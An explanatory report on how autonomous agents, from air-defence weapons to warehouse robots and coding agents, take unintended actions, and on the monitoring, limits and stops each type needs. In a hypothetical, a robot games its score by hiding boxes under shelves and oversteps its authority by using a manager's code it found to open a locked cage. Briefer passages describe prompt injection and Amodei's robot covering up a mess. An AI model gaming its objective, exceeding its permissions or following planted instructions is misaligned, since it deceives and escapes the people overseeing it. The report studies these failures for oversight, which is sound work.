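# Types of unintended action by autonomous agents and the oversight each type needs

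## What counts as an unintended action, and what a supervisor can do about it

Autonomous agents are machines and computer programs that carry out tasks on their own once somebody has started them, such as air-defence batteries, trading programs, self-driving cars and software assistants that write and run code. Sometimes an agent does something that nobody responsible for it intended. For example, when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, takes the story from a retired general's remarks on CNN in February 2007 and writes that the US Air Force nearly lost the jets. Everybody knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do when the jets crossed it.

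The F-22 failure is a borderline case because the aircraft carries a pilot and a computer shutdown is hardly a chosen action. But the fault gave no warning and affected all eight aircraft at once, and both features matter more in systems with no pilot aboard.

Here, "agent" means any system that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, defines an autonomous system as anything that performs a task on its own once activated, including toasters and thermostats. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a narrower definition: a system that assesses the state of its physical or digital surroundings and selects its actions on that basis, usually in pursuit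 of a goal. This excludes automated systems, which follow rules that permit no deviation. The boundary between autonomous and automated systems is hard to maintain in practice, and a simple rule-following program can do a great deal of damage, so the definition used here does not depend on that distinction.

An unintended action is something an agent does that the people responsible for it did not intend and that no attacker caused. An action can be unintended because of when or where it happens, as well as what it acts on. Scharre imagines an armed drone that, while on patrol during a crisis, fires on a legitimate enemy target when its operators wanted no shooting at all. An unintended action need not cause harm. UNIDIR uses "accident" only for failures that harm people in ways nobody intended, and "failure" as the wider term. The wider scope is more useful to a supervisor, who would also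 want to know about near misses.

Oversight is whatever people do to keep an agent acting as they intend. Scharre divides it into the operator's ability to predict how the system will behave in a given environment, including where it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it goes wrong. By the time an unintended action begins, prediction has usually failed, so the supervisor has to rely on correction.

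### The Pentagon's definitions

US military policy has its own definitions of these terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines "failure" as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Under this definition, a weapon can work exactly as designed and still fail if the design did not match what its users wanted. The definition lists many possible causes, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this list carried over from the 2012 version of the directive.

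The definition of "unintended engagement" did change. The 2012 wording, which Scharre reproduces, covered only force that caused actual damage to people or things the operators did not intend to target. The 2023 wording drops the condition of damage and covers force against anyone or anything that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. Both versions include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Read literally, only the new text covers a missile that an air-defence battery fires at a friendly aircraft and that misses. The new text also adds the commander's intention to the operator's, and the two can differ, for instance when a commander has called off a strike and the operator has not yet heard.

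In its 2023 definition of failure, the Department of Defense says that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. It does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could do by never firing. Anyone who supervises an agent faces the same trade-off. A trading program, for example, could avoid all wrong orders by placing no orders.

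These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. No revised text appears to have come out by early December 2026. States also have no common definition of lethal autonomous weapons to use in international talks, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

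### Misuse and attack

The definition of an unintended action excludes misuse and attacks. Misuse is when someone with access to an agent deliberately uses it to do harm, and the agent does what that person wants. In an attack, an adversary makes the agent act against the people responsible for it. One example is spoofing, which means sending a system false data, such as a counterfeit position signal. Another is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that a language-model agent will read, hoping it will follow them as if they came from its user.

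The distinction between attacks and accidents quickly becomes unclear. The Pentagon's list of causes of failure includes spoofing and enemy cyberattacks along with coding errors, and UNIDIR charts hacking and jamming beside poor training and bad interface design. There is a reasonable case for grouping them. An operator who sees a false target cannot tell from the screen whether an enemy decoy or an odd reflection caused it. The underlying weakness may also be the same. For example, a coding agent might read a note in a shared file saying that somebody should delete the old records, and delete them. The agent makes the same mistake whether an outsider planted the note, which would be prompt injection, or a colleague left it as a reminder to herself.

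Some misuse is hard to classify. A user who means no harm may use a system in conditions nobody has tested, and UNIDIR lists "user creativity/innovation" among the causes of failure. The user intended the use but not the result, so the result counts as an unintended action. If the user wants an outcome that the system's owner has forbidden, the classification depends on which of them is held responsible, and it seems better to acknowledge this than to settle it by definition.

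Attacks are still worth treating separately because attackers adapt. A check that catches nine in ten coding errors will probably keep doing so, but an attacker who learns of the check will look for a route it misses and use that route every time. How well a safeguard works against accidents is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against attackers. The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction elsewhere in the directive, where it repeatedly names interference by unauthorized parties as something to guard against in addition to unintended engagements.

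### In, on and out of the loop

A supervisor's options depend first on whether and when the agent's design lets a person intervene. With a human in the loop, the agent performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the agent and correct it in time.

Scharre illustrates this with a household thermostat. While the house is empty, the owner is out of the loop and finds out only on coming home whether the heating worked properly. If the thermostat is connected to a phone, the owner is on the loop, but only while looking at the phone and only if the phone can change the setting. The owner's position depends on the setup at a given moment, so it can change during the day even though the machine is the same.

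Each position can also exist in name only. Approval is pro forma, as Scharre notes, unless the approver has enough information to judge. A person on the loop has to receive the signal, understand that something is wrong and work out what to do about it, all while the system keeps running. Scharre writes that handing a distracted passenger the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic gives "merely the illusion of control". The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". By that test, if a system acts too fast for its supervisor to intervene in time, the human is out of the loop, even if the system is documented as supervised. How often real supervisors can keep up is an empirical question.

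A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent and raises an alarm or triggers a stop. A pre-action limit, such as a cap on the size of a trading order or a permission the agent lacks, blocks an action before it takes effect. A stop halts an agent that is already running. Stopping helps only if it leaves the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. For example, a car is in a safe state when parked on the hard shoulder but not when halted in the fast lane. A fighter jet flying over the Pacific is not in a safe state if all its computers have shut down.

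Directive 3000.09 combines several of these. It requires weapons to complete engagements within the timeframe and area the commander and operator intend, or else to break off or request further input from the operator.

### Damage potential

Scharre proposes that a supervisor with limited attention decide which agents to worry about by their damage potential, the damage a failing system could do before anyone corrects it. For weapons, he says this depends on five things: inherent hazard, how fast the system acts, how many actions it has available (its ammunition), how far it can reach geographically, and how long it takes to correct a failure. Inherent hazard comes from the task and its setting. For example, a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than among pedestrians, and a drone is less hazardous with a taser than with 2,000-pound bombs.

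He gives no formula, but a crude one shows how the parts fit together. Let *h* be the harm from one wrong action, *r* the number of wrong actions per minute once the fault has set in, *T* the minutes until somebody corrects it, and *N* the number of actions the system has available. Then

damage ≤ *h* × min(*N*, *r* × *T*)

with geographic reach entering through *h* and *r*, since a system that roams further can find more things, and worse things, to hit. Take an invented drone with six missiles that fires on a wrong target every ten minutes. If its operators correct it after half an hour, it has fired three times. After an hour it has fired all six, and further delay costs nothing because the magazine is empty.

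Two kinds of remedy follow from the formula. Faster monitoring lowers *T*, which helps only while *r* × *T* is below *N*. If an agent acts a thousand times a second, cutting a supervisor's reaction time from thirty seconds to twenty still allows twenty thousand actions. A pre-action limit lowers *N* or *h*, and works even if nobody is watching.

By design, damage potential does not include the probability of failure. Scharre defines risk as that probability together with the consequences of failure, and damage potential concerns only the consequences. He thinks testing can lower the probability but never bring it to zero, based on normal accident theory, according to which complex systems with little slack between their parts will eventually fail.

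### Two weapons with the same flaw

In his best illustration, Scharre compares two weapons that attack enemy radars. The HARM is a high-speed missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and homes in on the radar. The Harpy is a loitering munition that circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for a radar to dive into. Each can destroy one target and cannot return. Scharre supposes that both use the same targeting software, which mistakes some friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

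A person is in the loop for the HARM only at launch. The Department of Defense counts such fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The pilot who fires a HARM can consider whether the chosen radar stands next to a hospital, while whoever launches a Harpy can judge only whether radars in the region are generally worth attacking.

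The Harpy's flight time of two and a half hours is about 33 times the other weapon's four and a half minutes, but the chance of a wrong strike rises by the same factor only under some assumptions. Suppose that both weapons search for their whole flight, that wrong targets turn up at random at the same constant rate for each, and that nothing else ends the search. The chance of meeting at least one wrong target in *t* minutes of flight is then 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate per minute.

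| Wrong targets met, on average | HARM, 4.5 minutes | Harpy, 150 minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 minutes | 0.045% | 1.5% | 33 |
| One per 100 minutes | 4.4% | 78% | 18 |
| One per 10 minutes | 36% | nearly 100% | 2.8 |

So the ratio of flight times equals the ratio of risks only when wrong targets are rare. When they are common, the missile with the shorter flight time is also likely to attack one. If the area contains nothing that the software could mistake for an enemy radar, both risks are zero, however long the missiles fly.

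The assumptions behind this ratio could make it too low or too high. The HARM's seeker is active for only a short part of the flight and covers a smaller area, which would push the true ratio above 33. The Harpy's search ends when it finds a target, so in a region full of real enemy radars it may spend ten minutes in the air instead of 150, which lowers the ratio. It is impossible to tell which effect is larger without knowing what is on the ground.

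A longer flight also does not make a single strike worse. It mostly raises the chance of hitting a wrong target. A Harpy and a HARM each carry one warhead, so *N* is 1 for both, and each can destroy only one wrong target. Scharre writes that the Harpy has the greater damage potential even if the warheads are the same size, because its greater freedom in space and time makes it more likely to find a wrong target. That seems to combine probability and consequence, which his own definitions keep separate.

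The consequences grow when a unit launches more than one weapon. Suppose it launches one every ten minutes and can see what each one hits. With HARMs, the operator can see the first mistake before launching the second missile, and can stop firing. With Harpies, fifteen with the same faulty software could be in the air before the first ends its two-and-a-half-hour flight, and Scharre points out that they may be impossible to recall.

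The eight F-22s illustrate Scharre's point about identical systems. A software flaw in one unit is likely to be present in every unit of that type, so a military has to consider the damage that all the units in operation could do together. People may make mistakes more often, but they tend to make different ones, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way. Crews who share a drill and a display may vary less than he allows. When a whole fleet shares a flaw, however, the first failure is a useful warning about every other unit, provided that somebody notices it and can stop the rest.

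Scharre also describes a hypothetical drone that loiters like the Harpy but radios each target to a controller and fires only on approval. He puts its damage potential close to the HARM's, although it may search for hours. A long search is dangerous when nobody can object during it. With several missiles and no controller, the same drone could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

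None of this depends on why the agent went wrong. Suppose a Harpy destroys a radar that nobody wanted destroyed. Perhaps the radar was friendly and the software mistook it for an enemy one, the kind of error behind the Patriot air-defence shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. Or perhaps the software correctly recognized an enemy radar, but a ceasefire had begun an hour after launch. The warhead, flight time and potential damage are the same in both cases. But a monitor that checked the target against a list of friendly positions might catch the first error and would always miss the second. Catching the second requires checking whether the order still stands. A recall signal would help there, because the commanders know about the ceasefire before the strike. This example is invented, so we need evidence from real systems to judge whether a supervisor who knows the type of error can work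 out what to watch and how to stop it.

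## How unintended actions have been classified

Knowing the type of an error helps a supervisor only if people can tell the types apart. Researchers have classified the unintended actions of weapons, robots and software agents in many ways. Some sort them by what the machine visibly did, others by what caused the action or by how the harm came about. The same event can therefore fall into different categories under different classifications, even when each is applied correctly.

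### What each classification sorts

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts by outward behaviour. In her method of hazard analysis, known as STPA, engineers take each command that a controller can give and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller fails to give the command when safety requires it.
- It gives the command when doing so is dangerous.
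- It gives the command too early, too late or out of order.
- It keeps the command going for too long or stops it too soon.

The doors of an automatic train, for example, could stay shut during a fire, open between stations, open a few seconds before the train stops, or close while passengers are still getting off. Engineers can list these possibilities before any of them occurs and without knowing what might cause them. But a door could open between stations because a speed sensor has failed or because somebody wrote a faulty rule for opening it, and the two causes need different repairs.

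A 2016 UNIDIR chart, which came out of a meeting of experts, groups possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons by where they arise, such as the user, the interface, the environment or the adversary. Several entries resemble the types of unintended action defined here: civilian objects that a weapon may mistake for targets, a change after launch in the circumstances that justify lethal force, and a "flash war" in which systems trigger each other. The entries are only examples, though, and UNIDIR gives no rule for choosing between them when several apply.

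In the same year, Dario Amodei and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes five problems in designing systems that learn, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because people can check its choices only occasionally. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop, or carry habits from a factory floor into an office where they are dangerous. All five problems concern how designers set a goal and train a system to pursue it. The list does not cover orders that have expired or harm caused by several robots responding to one another.

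*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six routes to harm, based on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. Three involve an intention to harm: systems built for it, misuse and attacks. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as designed but does damage in the setting where it is deployed. For example, Chicago's police installed a system that detects gunfire by sound. Its alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers became slower to reach people who had called 911.

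Hoffmann then checked the six routes against a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to an AI failure. That category covers any error, malfunction, loss of performance or biased output. It would group together a robot with a broken wheel, a camera that mistakes a person for a post, and a program that games its score, although a supervisor needs to distinguish these cases.

Other lists consist of failure modes, which are recognizable ways that a particular kind of system goes wrong. Microsoft published one for AI agents in April 2025. It separates safety failures from security failures, and failures new to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes after a year in which company staff attacked deployed agents to find weaknesses. Nearly all seven are attacks, such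 as instructions hidden in an image, so they fall outside the definition of an unintended action.

How a classification treats attacks depends on its purpose. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by the intent of the person who deployed the agent. If an agent leaks data after reading an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page, the harm counts as unintentional. The deployer's intent matters because the paper aims to trace agents to their owners, and an innocent owner will not try to evade the trace.

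*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects into 34 types. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages and poor error handling. Odd behaviour by the agent was the symptom in only 24 cases, compared with 80 for data errors and 68 for errors while the program was running. These counts are a poor guide to how often agents act against people's intentions, because the cases come from GitHub, where developers report and repair bugs. Someone whose agent runs without errors but deletes the wrong folder may never file a report there. Classifications that start from incidents or user complaints, such as the framework from the research organization GovAI and a 33-category study of coding agents, should include more of these cases.

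The best-known list of failures in groups of language-model agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes in three categories: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, record both the cause and the effect of a failure, along with the condition under which it occurs. They reviewed 445 deployments of Sentry, an uncrewed research submersible. Something departed from the plan in 192 of them (43%), but only 24 (5%) ended in an aborted mission. On one dive, a methane sensor mounted on the outside caused so much uneven drag that Sentry strayed from its lines at speeds above 0.6 metres per second. The operators limited later surveys to that speed. The condition was more useful here than the cause because they could act on it immediately.

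### One shootdown in several categories

In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. People decided to fire, so the shootdown was not an autonomous action in the strict sense, but it is still a good test case because so many investigators have studied it.

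Under Leveson's method, the launch would count as a command given when it was dangerous. It fits two entries on UNIDIR's chart: a civilian object mistaken for a target, and a badly designed interface. By Hoffmann's definitions, it looks like a failure of human oversight, because the machine's data were right and the people misread them. Thierauf and Scheutz would probably record human error as the cause. In the classification developed below, it is a misidentification.

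These labels are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. An engineer who starts from the dangerous command will look for conditions under which the ship should block a launch. One who starts from the interface will redesign the display, one who starts from oversight will change how crews train, and one who starts from misidentification will want a separate check of the aircraft's identity.

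### Whether sorting errors can prevent accidents

Some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably prevent accidents of this kind. Scharre's doubts about testing draw on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways the operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads before anybody can respond. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled ones need central control, and it is hard to have both. Safeguards can increase the risk, because each one adds parts that may interact. If Perrow is right, a catalogue of past errors is of limited use for prevention, since the next accident will come from a combination that is not in it.

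Supporters of high-reliability theory reply that some organizations, including aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, run hazardous technology with very few accidents. They credit constant training, backup systems, trust in experienced front-line staff and a habit of learning from mistakes. On this view, classifying errors is worth the effort because it is part of how such organizations learn. Political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of the two theories, which UNIDIR reproduces, includes the objection that organizations deny responsibility and report accidents badly, which cripples their attempts to learn.

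Ding thinks both theories begin their analysis too late, because contractors and procurement officials make the most important decisions years before a crew touches the system. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. The US military has typically bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which developers finish each stage before starting the next. As a result, users first test the product when it is too late to change the basic design.

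Supporters of each theory can find support in the Vincennes case. A normal accident theorist can point to a possible coincidence in the track numbers, the labels that Aegis attaches to aircraft. Aegis may have given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of a descending aircraft. A high-reliability theorist can point to the crew's inexperience. One of the officers in charge was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Ding cites Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, who argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on scratch pads.

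Ding has some good evidence for his reading. Government auditors criticized the testing of Aegis in a report based on interviews that ended before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot have shaped what people told them. But anyone who searches a large project's history for an ignored warning will probably find one, even if the project never had an accident. It seems clearer that investigators find causes where they look. The Navy's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that developed the system.

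Ding's account also shows that correctly diagnosing a fault may not prevent an accident. In 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 US soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting it. Technical specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

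Classifying errors prevents accidents only if the results reach someone who can still change the system. But classification has a more modest use even if Perrow is right. A supervisor can notice that a machine is moving differently from its commands, and stop it, without having foreseen the odd combination of causes behind it.

### Six questions in order

The classification below is a new synthesis of earlier ones, not an established standard. It uses six questions to sort actions that have already begun, according to where they departed from what people intended. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) similarly turned the risks of military autonomy into 565 questions under 13 headings, which commanders could use as a checklist before an operation.

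1. Did the machinery carry out the action that the agent selected? If not, this is a malfunction.
2. Was the thing acted on what the agent took it to be? If not, this is a misidentification.
3. Was the order still valid? If not, this is a stale order.
4. Did the stated goal match the intended one? If not, and the agent satisfied the goal as stated, this is specification gaming.
5. Were the means permitted? If not, the agent overstepped its authority.
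6. Would the action have been harmless without other agents' responses? If so, this is an interaction effect.

Malfunction is the residual class. The question about it comes first only to rule out cases in which the agent's choice was not the problem. The next questions concern the agent's beliefs, then its instructions, then other agents. Evidence tends to be harder to find for the later questions. Investigators can often answer the first from motor logs, while the answer to the fourth may depend on what one manager had in mind. The last question is included because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes, accidents can arise between controllers even when every component works as designed, and checking each component would not reveal them.

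If an action passes the first five questions and would have done the same harm with no other agent present, people probably intended it and now regret it. If they didn't intend it, someone has answered one of the questions wrongly.

### A robot told to clear an aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot with wheels, a camera and a lifting arm receives an order to clear aisle 7 so a forklift can get through. Small changes to this example produce each of the six types of unintended action.

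| Type | What happens | Revealing signal | Suitable stop | Safeguard that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The robot selects a slow turn, but a worn coupling slips and the arm swings into a shelf | The measured movement differs from the command | Brakes that lock without power | A review of the robot's plan, which was sound |
| Misidentification | It takes a crate of customers' orders for empty packaging and crushes it | The crate weighs 14 kg, too much for an empty one | A pause before crushing, so that a person can look | A list of permitted actions, since it may crush empty crates |
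| Stale order | The manager cancels the forklift and staff restock the aisle, but the robot finishes charging and carries the new stock away | The order conflicts with the current schedule | A recall that also deletes queued copies of the order | Object recognition, which identifies every box correctly |
| Specification gaming | Its score counts the boxes that a camera can see in the aisle, so it pushes them under the shelves | A stock count that plays no part in the score | A halt for every robot with the same score, until somebody corrects it | The score, which shows success |
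| Overstepping authority | A locked cage is in the way, so it opens the cage with a manager's code that it found in a shared file | Use of a code that nobody issued to the robot | A lock that refuses the code from a robot | An inspection of the aisle, which is clear and undamaged |
| Interaction effect | It moves boxes into aisle 8, and the robot clearing aisle 8 moves them back | The same boxes keep moving and neither aisle clears | A pause for both robots at once | A monitor on either robot alone, which shows normal work |

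These entries are predictions from the definitions, not findings. Some depend on details that a designer could easily overlook. A stop command may travel through the same electronics that have failed, so the brakes for a malfunctioning arm should work independently of those electronics. Cutting the power could drop a raised load on somebody. In the last case, stopping only the robot in aisle 7 would leave the other robot piling boxes around it.

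The types matter mainly when people decide which signals to collect and, after a stop, what to repair before restarting. A supervisor does not know the type when the trouble starts. An unexpectedly empty aisle could result from a misidentification, a stale order or a shortcut to a better score. An emergency stop button would halt the robot in any of these cases, so the supervisor should not delay pressing it to work through six questions. But the supervisor needs a reason to press it, and a robot following a stale order looks exactly like one doing its job well. Only a comparison with the schedule would reveal the error.

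### A real malfunction: the gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The defence minister said that eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and that technicians had just repaired the one that failed (Mail & Guardian, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, 2007).

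Some early reports pointed to software as a possible cause. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, quoted a witness named Young, who had seen a gun of this kind go out of control several times during trials. Young had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. An expert from the defence publisher Jane's thought a mechanical cause more likely, and suggested in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) that a jammed shell could have set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

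In January 2008, the military's board of inquiry identified a different mechanical cause, a broken link between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. Semono, a reporter for the Mail & Guardian, wrote that the board's technical committee had also learned of a pin failure on a 35 mm gun in another country. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the police, like the board, blamed a mechanical error and not negligence or software.

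A mechanical cause is fairly well established, given two official investigations and a named broken part, but the details are less certain. *Accident investigation* (Kirsten, 2008) describes the technical committee's task as investigating a failure that a review board had already identified, so the committee may not have searched afresh for other causes. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, asked why the gun's other safety pins had not kept it within its firing area, as they should have. He was still demanding the report's release in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

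Even the length of the burst is in dispute. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun emptied two 250-round magazines. The minister told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. The two accounts cannot both be right, because the gun would have had to fire 4,000 shells a second to empty both magazines in that time.

The type of error is more certain than its exact cause. A jammed shell, a broken link and a fault in the software that drives the motors would all count as malfunctions, because in each case the gun did something that no person or program had selected. It would be a misidentification only if the fire-control computer had selected the wrong target, and none of these accounts suggests that.

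If the minister's figure is correct, the burst ended before anybody could have reacted to it. Hosken and colleagues describe an officer who tried to stop the gun and could not. A check on the gun's choice of target would not have helped either. That leaves physical precautions taken in advance, such as solid stops that limit how far a gun can turn and rules that keep people out of its reach.

### Mixed cases

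Many incidents involve more than one kind of failure. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the MAST failure taxonomy to 310 logs of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes for the strongest of the three models, Gemini-3-Flash, and 5.3 for the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B. In GPT-OSS-120B's runs, a small early mismatch often led to a larger departure from the task and then to complete derailment.

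Some of these modes also appeared in successful runs. More than 90% of successful runs by the third model, Kimi-K2, included repeated steps, which MAST lists as a failure mode. Repetition can be sensible in this work, for example when an agent checks again whether a service has recovered. So a label that describes behaviour is not enough to show that something went wrong.

Classifying a mixed case starts with the earliest action that departed from what people intended, even if a later one did the damage. If that action fails several of the six questions, the first one it fails determines the main type, and the others it fails determine secondary types.

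If the warehouse robot starts on aisle 7 after the manager has cancelled the job, and then crushes a full crate that it mistakes for an empty one, the main type is a stale order and misidentification is secondary. Better object recognition would save the crate but not the shelves, while recalling the order would save both. The main type identifies where the trouble began, which may not be the easiest place to stop it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital suffered from both a botched software installation and a program that repeated orders it had already filled, and a safeguard against either problem might have limited the loss.

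Amodei's vase example is harder to classify. The robot cleaned the room as its owner wanted, and nobody had told it not to break anything. The stated goal left out something the owner cared about, so the case falls under the fourth question, although "gaming" is too strong a word for clumsiness. If the owner had written a rule against touching the vase, the same accident would count as overstepping authority. This difference matters for oversight because a monitor can enforce a written rule.

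### Intentions in hindsight

The word "intended" causes more trouble than the order of the questions. People rarely form an intention about something they have not imagined, and after an accident almost everyone is sure they never wanted it. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum that runs from unforeseeable consequences through negligence to reckless disregard of obvious harm. Where the evidence is unclear, she assumes the harm was unintentional, which is reasonable but favours those who kept the fewest records.

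A partial remedy is to judge intentions only from records made before the outcome, such as the order, the schedule, the list of permissions and the design documents. A manager who set a target of 40 aisles an hour cannot claim to have wanted careful work all along. The remedy fails when nobody wrote anything down, which is probably common with language-model agents given their orders in a casual sentence or two.

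Whether an act is unintended also depends on whose intentions count. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that belong to different people and keep some information private. Among such agents, an act can be loyal to one agent's owner and a failure for another's, and some of the paper's failure modes have no counterpart in MAST. The fourth and fifth questions need to name the person or organization whose intentions count, or two honest coders could give opposite answers.

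### Agreement between coders

Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If *p* is the observed share of matching labels and *c* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. MAST's human annotators reached 0.88 after several rounds of discussion and revision. A language model that applied MAST matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). If the 94% is taken as *p*, the formula gives a *c* of about 74%, so the raw accuracy overstates how well the model matched the experts. A *c* that high is plausible if most of the 14 modes are absent from most logs, since two coders who usually answer "absent" will usually agree.

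Agreement on how to classify failures drops as categories become finer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators who could consult the definitions had a Jaccard score (the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number either chose) of 0.82 on broad categories and 0.73 on narrow ones. In a test described in *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models given the same information and definitions still disagreed about the detailed causes of failures.

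Even deciding whether something has failed can be hard. Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models label their submersible reports, and the models agreed fully on 264 of 387 cases (68%). GPT-4o labeled some missions as failures that Claude labeled as successes, because the missions had met their goals despite a problem. The researchers settled the remaining 123 cases by hand.

Annotators agree much more after discussion. When Shah and colleagues chose projects for their study, two annotators decided whether each one was really an agent project. Their kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements and tightened the criteria. It is less clear whether a third person who read the criteria but missed the discussion would do as well.

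Nobody has yet measured how often coders agree on the six questions. Agreement would probably be highest for malfunctions, where coders can use logs to settle the matter, and lowest for goals and permissions. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main MAST label. At that rate, coders would disagree on the main type of one incident in eight, and a supervisor who guarded against only that type might be guarding against the wrong error. Recording secondary types would take little extra work and would cover some of these disagreements.

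## Accident investigations of misidentification: air defence and self-driving cars

Governments often investigate when an agent mistakes one thing for another and somebody dies, so records of misidentification are unusually detailed. Official investigators have access to radar recordings, vehicle logs and witnesses that outsiders do not. They can often establish the order of events to a fraction of a second, and sometimes what each person knew at each point.

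Investigators leave out different things depending on who they are and what their task is. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Military boards of inquiry are less free. Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that their members are typically military operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so they tend not to look into how contractors designed the system. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, according to the report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, but they could not determine which video staff had shown the state's Department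 of Motor Vehicles. They did not interview the regulators, and they left the question of the cars' safety to others.

Investigations are a poor guide to how often an error occurs, because they usually begin only after an accident. The San Francisco accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in just over five million miles of driving. If such injuries happen at random and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had used simulations as well as driving records, and simulations contain only the situations engineers think to include.

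Near misses are seldom investigated. Ding writes that before 2003 pilots feared flying near American Patriot batteries because the radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. Regulators can look for patterns in smaller incidents. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, did this with Cruise's self-driving cars, drawing on two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Four reports can show that a problem recurs, but not how often.

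### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its crew can fire on the computer's recommendation or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days.

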